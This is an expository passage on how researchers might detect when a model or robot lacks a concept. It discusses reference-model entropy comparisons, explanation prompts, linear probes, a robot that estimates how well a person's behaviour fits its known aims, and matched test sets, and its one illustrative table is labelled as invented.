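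### A stronger model as the reference

A stronger model can stand in for a more knowledgeable source. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* to sort a small model's uncertainty about the next piece of text by whether more knowledge would remove it. For example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one right continuation, Sweden, while "Vänern is" has many good ones. A small model may be equally unsure after both, but a larger one should be unsure only after the second.

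They selected places where the small model's entropy was in a narrow range, such as 2 to 3 bits, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four to eight equally likely continuations. They labelled a place "knowable" if the large model's entropy was close to zero, and put it in the other group if the large model was about as uncertain as the small one. Then they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the small model's internal state alone.

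With Llama models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.54 for the small model's entropy. Without further training, the same probe scored 0.82 on computer code and 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer sites. This is strong evidence that a model's internal state can be used to distinguish two cases in which its overall uncertainty is nearly the same. Ahdritz and colleagues also balanced the groups by the piece of text just before each gap, so the probe couldn't succeed just by learning that almost anything can follow a full stop.

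The task was easier than real use because it excluded places where the large model's uncertainty was intermediate. Including those places lowered accuracy for one pair of models from the high 80s to about 75%.

A reference model can also have the same gaps in knowledge as the small model. If both models' predictions about a fact are uncertain, the method classifies the fact as inherently unpredictable. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest reducing this problem with a larger reference model. A larger model won't necessarily help with missing concepts, since the models in each of their families had the same training data, and an idea absent from that data would be absent from both models.

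Confident errors are a bigger problem for the method, because it examines only places where the small model is unsure. Two models trained on physics from before 1900 might both confidently attribute the Sun's heat to gravity, and the method would then never test that question. Wu and Xiao found that different models make most of the same errors, which suggests that shared confident errors like this are common.

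A reference model trained on later text would have learned the concept of fusion, but also facts about later elections, books and wars. Any of these could make it confident where the older model was unsure, so the comparison would still mix missing facts with missing concepts. The original experiment mainly tested missing information, because its knowable continuations were mostly names, dates and technical terms.

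### Supplying the concept

The most direct way to find out whether an answer depends on a concept is to explain the concept and ask again. But an explanation can help for other reasons, so a fair test compares four versions of each question:

1. The question alone.
2. The question with an irrelevant explanation of similar length and style, in case any extra text changes the answer.
3. The question with the model's own explanation of the topic, in case the model had the idea and needed only a prompt to use it.
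4. The question with the correct explanation.

If the third version helps as much as the fourth, the model already had the concept. If only the fourth helps, the model lacked something that the explanation supplied. Wu and Xiao used a similar design, comparing questions with no definition, with the model's own definition and with the source's definition. A short explanation that a model had written after reading the source also raised accuracy to 95%, nearly as high as the source's definition did, so the improvement didn't depend on the source's exact wording.

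A gain from the correct explanation alone doesn't show whether the model lacked a fact or a concept, but testing it on new questions can help. If someone tells a model that a quarter of a "dorn" remains after two nights, it can repeat that fact but may not be able to say what remains after five. If they explain that a dorn is a debt that halves whenever the debtor sleeps, it can work out that 1/32 remains. An explanation that lets a model answer many questions it doesn't mention has supplied something more like a concept, provided it doesn't contain answers the model could copy.

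The boundary remains somewhat arbitrary. "Trademarks means only the names in Exhibit A" is a single fact about a contract, but it too settles many questions. Reporting how much explanation a model needed and how far it could apply that explanation would be more informative than the labels alone.

If no explanation helps, the model may be unable to represent the factor, but the explanations may also be bad or the model too weak to use them. The method also requires someone who already has the concept, so researchers can use it to find which test answers depend on that concept, but not to warn a user about a concept that nobody has.

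### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also check whether a factor changes the model's internal state. They prepare pairs of inputs that differ only in that factor and train a probe to tell the resulting states apart. If the probe does better than chance on new pairs, the factor is representable for that model, because by the invariance argument no probe could do so if the states were identical.

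Failure is much harder to interpret, because a linear probe can miss information that is in the internal state. Suppose two numbers in that state, a and b, are each either 0 or 1, and the factor is present when exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of a and b. If all four combinations are equally common, its AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights. Yet (a − b)² is 1 when the factor is present and 0 when it is absent.

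Ahdritz and colleagues found a milder version of this in Pythia, another family of language models. On a 1.4-billion-parameter model, a linear probe reached 0.86 and a nonlinear probe reached 0.91. Probes on the middle layers generally worked best.

They also tried a test that needs no probe. They put a possible completion, such as "Vänern is the largest lake in Norway", before the original prompt and checked whether the model copied it. A model should copy more readily when it is unsure about a question with one right answer than when many continuations are good. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC was about 0.7. For Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, it was only about 0.54, no better than using entropy alone. Probes worked on a somewhat larger Pythia model, so someone who tried only the copying test might have wrongly concluded that the Pythia family had no such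 signal.

To prove that a system cannot represent a factor, researchers would need to show that its complete internal state stays the same when the factor changes. That is easy for the brightness-only camera but will rarely be possible for a language model, because almost any change to the prompt changes some part of the model's state.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model has the concept either. A classifier trained on a camera's raw pixels might separate cats from dogs, but that wouldn't mean the camera has a concept of a dog. Altering the state, as Che and Li did, can show whether the model uses the information, but an alteration with no effect doesn't rule this out, because the model may carry the same information elsewhere.

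### A robot that discounts some corrections

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm with a built-in signal for missing concepts. The robot learned how to carry a cup from a person moving its arm. It could represent only three things the person might care about: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop.

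For each possible mixture of these aims, the robot calculated the cost of a path and assumed that

P(path) is proportional to e^(−β · cost).

The number β measures how closely the person seems to follow the aim. Suppose one of two paths scores 1 point lower on that aim. With β = 0, a person is equally likely to take either. With β = 3, they take the lower-scoring path only about 5% of the time, so seeing them take it is evidence for a low β. Earlier methods usually fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate it along with the aim, so that a low β for every possible aim would indicate that none of them explained what the person was doing.

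When 12 people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of their demonstrations gave a high β for the right aim. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot couldn't consider as an aim, β was low for every aim.

In a second experiment, people pushed the robot's arm to correct it while it moved. The robot changed its aims less when the features it knew explained the push poorly. In a study with 12 participants, this significantly reduced errors when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and made no significant difference when it had the feature. Without the feature, the robot still didn't learn what the person wanted, but it was less likely to learn something false.

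This comes closer to testing a missing concept than most experiments on language models. The researchers assumed that the robot always had the positions of the person and the objects, so the necessary data were available, but its hypothesis space did not include distance from the person. A programmer could have added that with one formula, so it was close to a constructible concept, except that it would come from a programmer rather than from an explanation.

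The signal failed when a known aim happened to fit the person's behavior. From another starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes also kept the cup well away from the laptop, so the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. As with the usual meaning of "Trademarks", an available explanation fitted well enough to hide the fact that the right one was missing.

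The robot could also mistake clumsiness for a missing feature. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, the best path by the robot's formula was to lower the cup at once and keep it low. Most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration often left the robot unsure of their aim, even though it could represent that aim. It identified the right aim when all 12 demonstrations were combined.

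More demonstrations help when people make different mistakes, because those mistakes tend to cancel out, while a missing aim shifts the path in the same direction each time. The lack-of-fit test uses repeats in much the same way. But if everyone shares a habit, such as lowering a cup gradually, repetition won't remove its effect. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act. They also expect more trouble with larger hypothesis spaces, where some hypothesis may fit almost any single demonstration. This problem would presumably be much worse for language models.

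### Matching the questions

A decisive test of a warning signal would need two sets of questions. In the first, the model would have every concept it needed but would find it hard to choose among the options. In the second, the right answer would depend on a concept that researchers had kept out of its training. They would choose the questions so that the model was equally accurate and confident on both sets, so a signal that only tracked difficulty couldn't separate them.

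The numbers in this table are invented to show what such a test might find.

| Invented result | Hard among known options | Depends on a withheld concept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without an explanation | 60% | 60% | |
| Average stated confidence | 75% | 75% | |
| Right after an explanation of the concept | 61% | 92% | |
| Warnings from a caveat on everything | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Warnings from low confidence | 30% | 30% | 0.50 |
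| Warnings from a selective signal | 20% | 60% | 0.70 |

The third row checks that the second set depends on the concept, and the irrelevant and self-written explanations would be further checks. With 200 questions in each set, the selective signal would put warnings on 40 questions in the first set and 120 in the second. The chance that an answer depended on the missing concept would then be 75% for questions with a warning and 33% for those without one.

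Researchers should pair individual questions on which the model is similarly confident, because two sets with the same average confidence can still have different distributions of confidence. Suppose the model is 75% confident on every question in the first set, but 50% confident on half of the second and 100% confident on the rest. Both averages are 75%, yet a rule that warns whenever confidence is below 60% would have an AUROC of 0.75 without detecting a missing concept. Researchers should also pair right answers with right answers and wrong with wrong. Ahdritz and colleagues set a partial precedent by using narrow ranges of entropy, but they matched only the small model's uncertainty and mainly tested facts.

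A model may be confidently wrong on many questions that depend on a missing concept. To match these, the first set would need questions that the model gets confidently wrong for other reasons, such as having learned a false date. Questions in the two sets should also be similar in length, topic and vocabulary. Otherwise a detector could succeed by recognising physics questions or unfamiliar words. Researchers should test any trained detector on concepts left out of its training, since it might have learned to recognise only the concepts it was trained on.

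Researchers could also train two copies of the model, one with the concept in its training text and one without, and give both the same questions, which would remove differences in wording. A useful signal should appear more often in the copy without the concept, but only on questions that depend on it. This comparison couldn't replace the matched sets, because the copy with the concept would probably also be more accurate and more confident.
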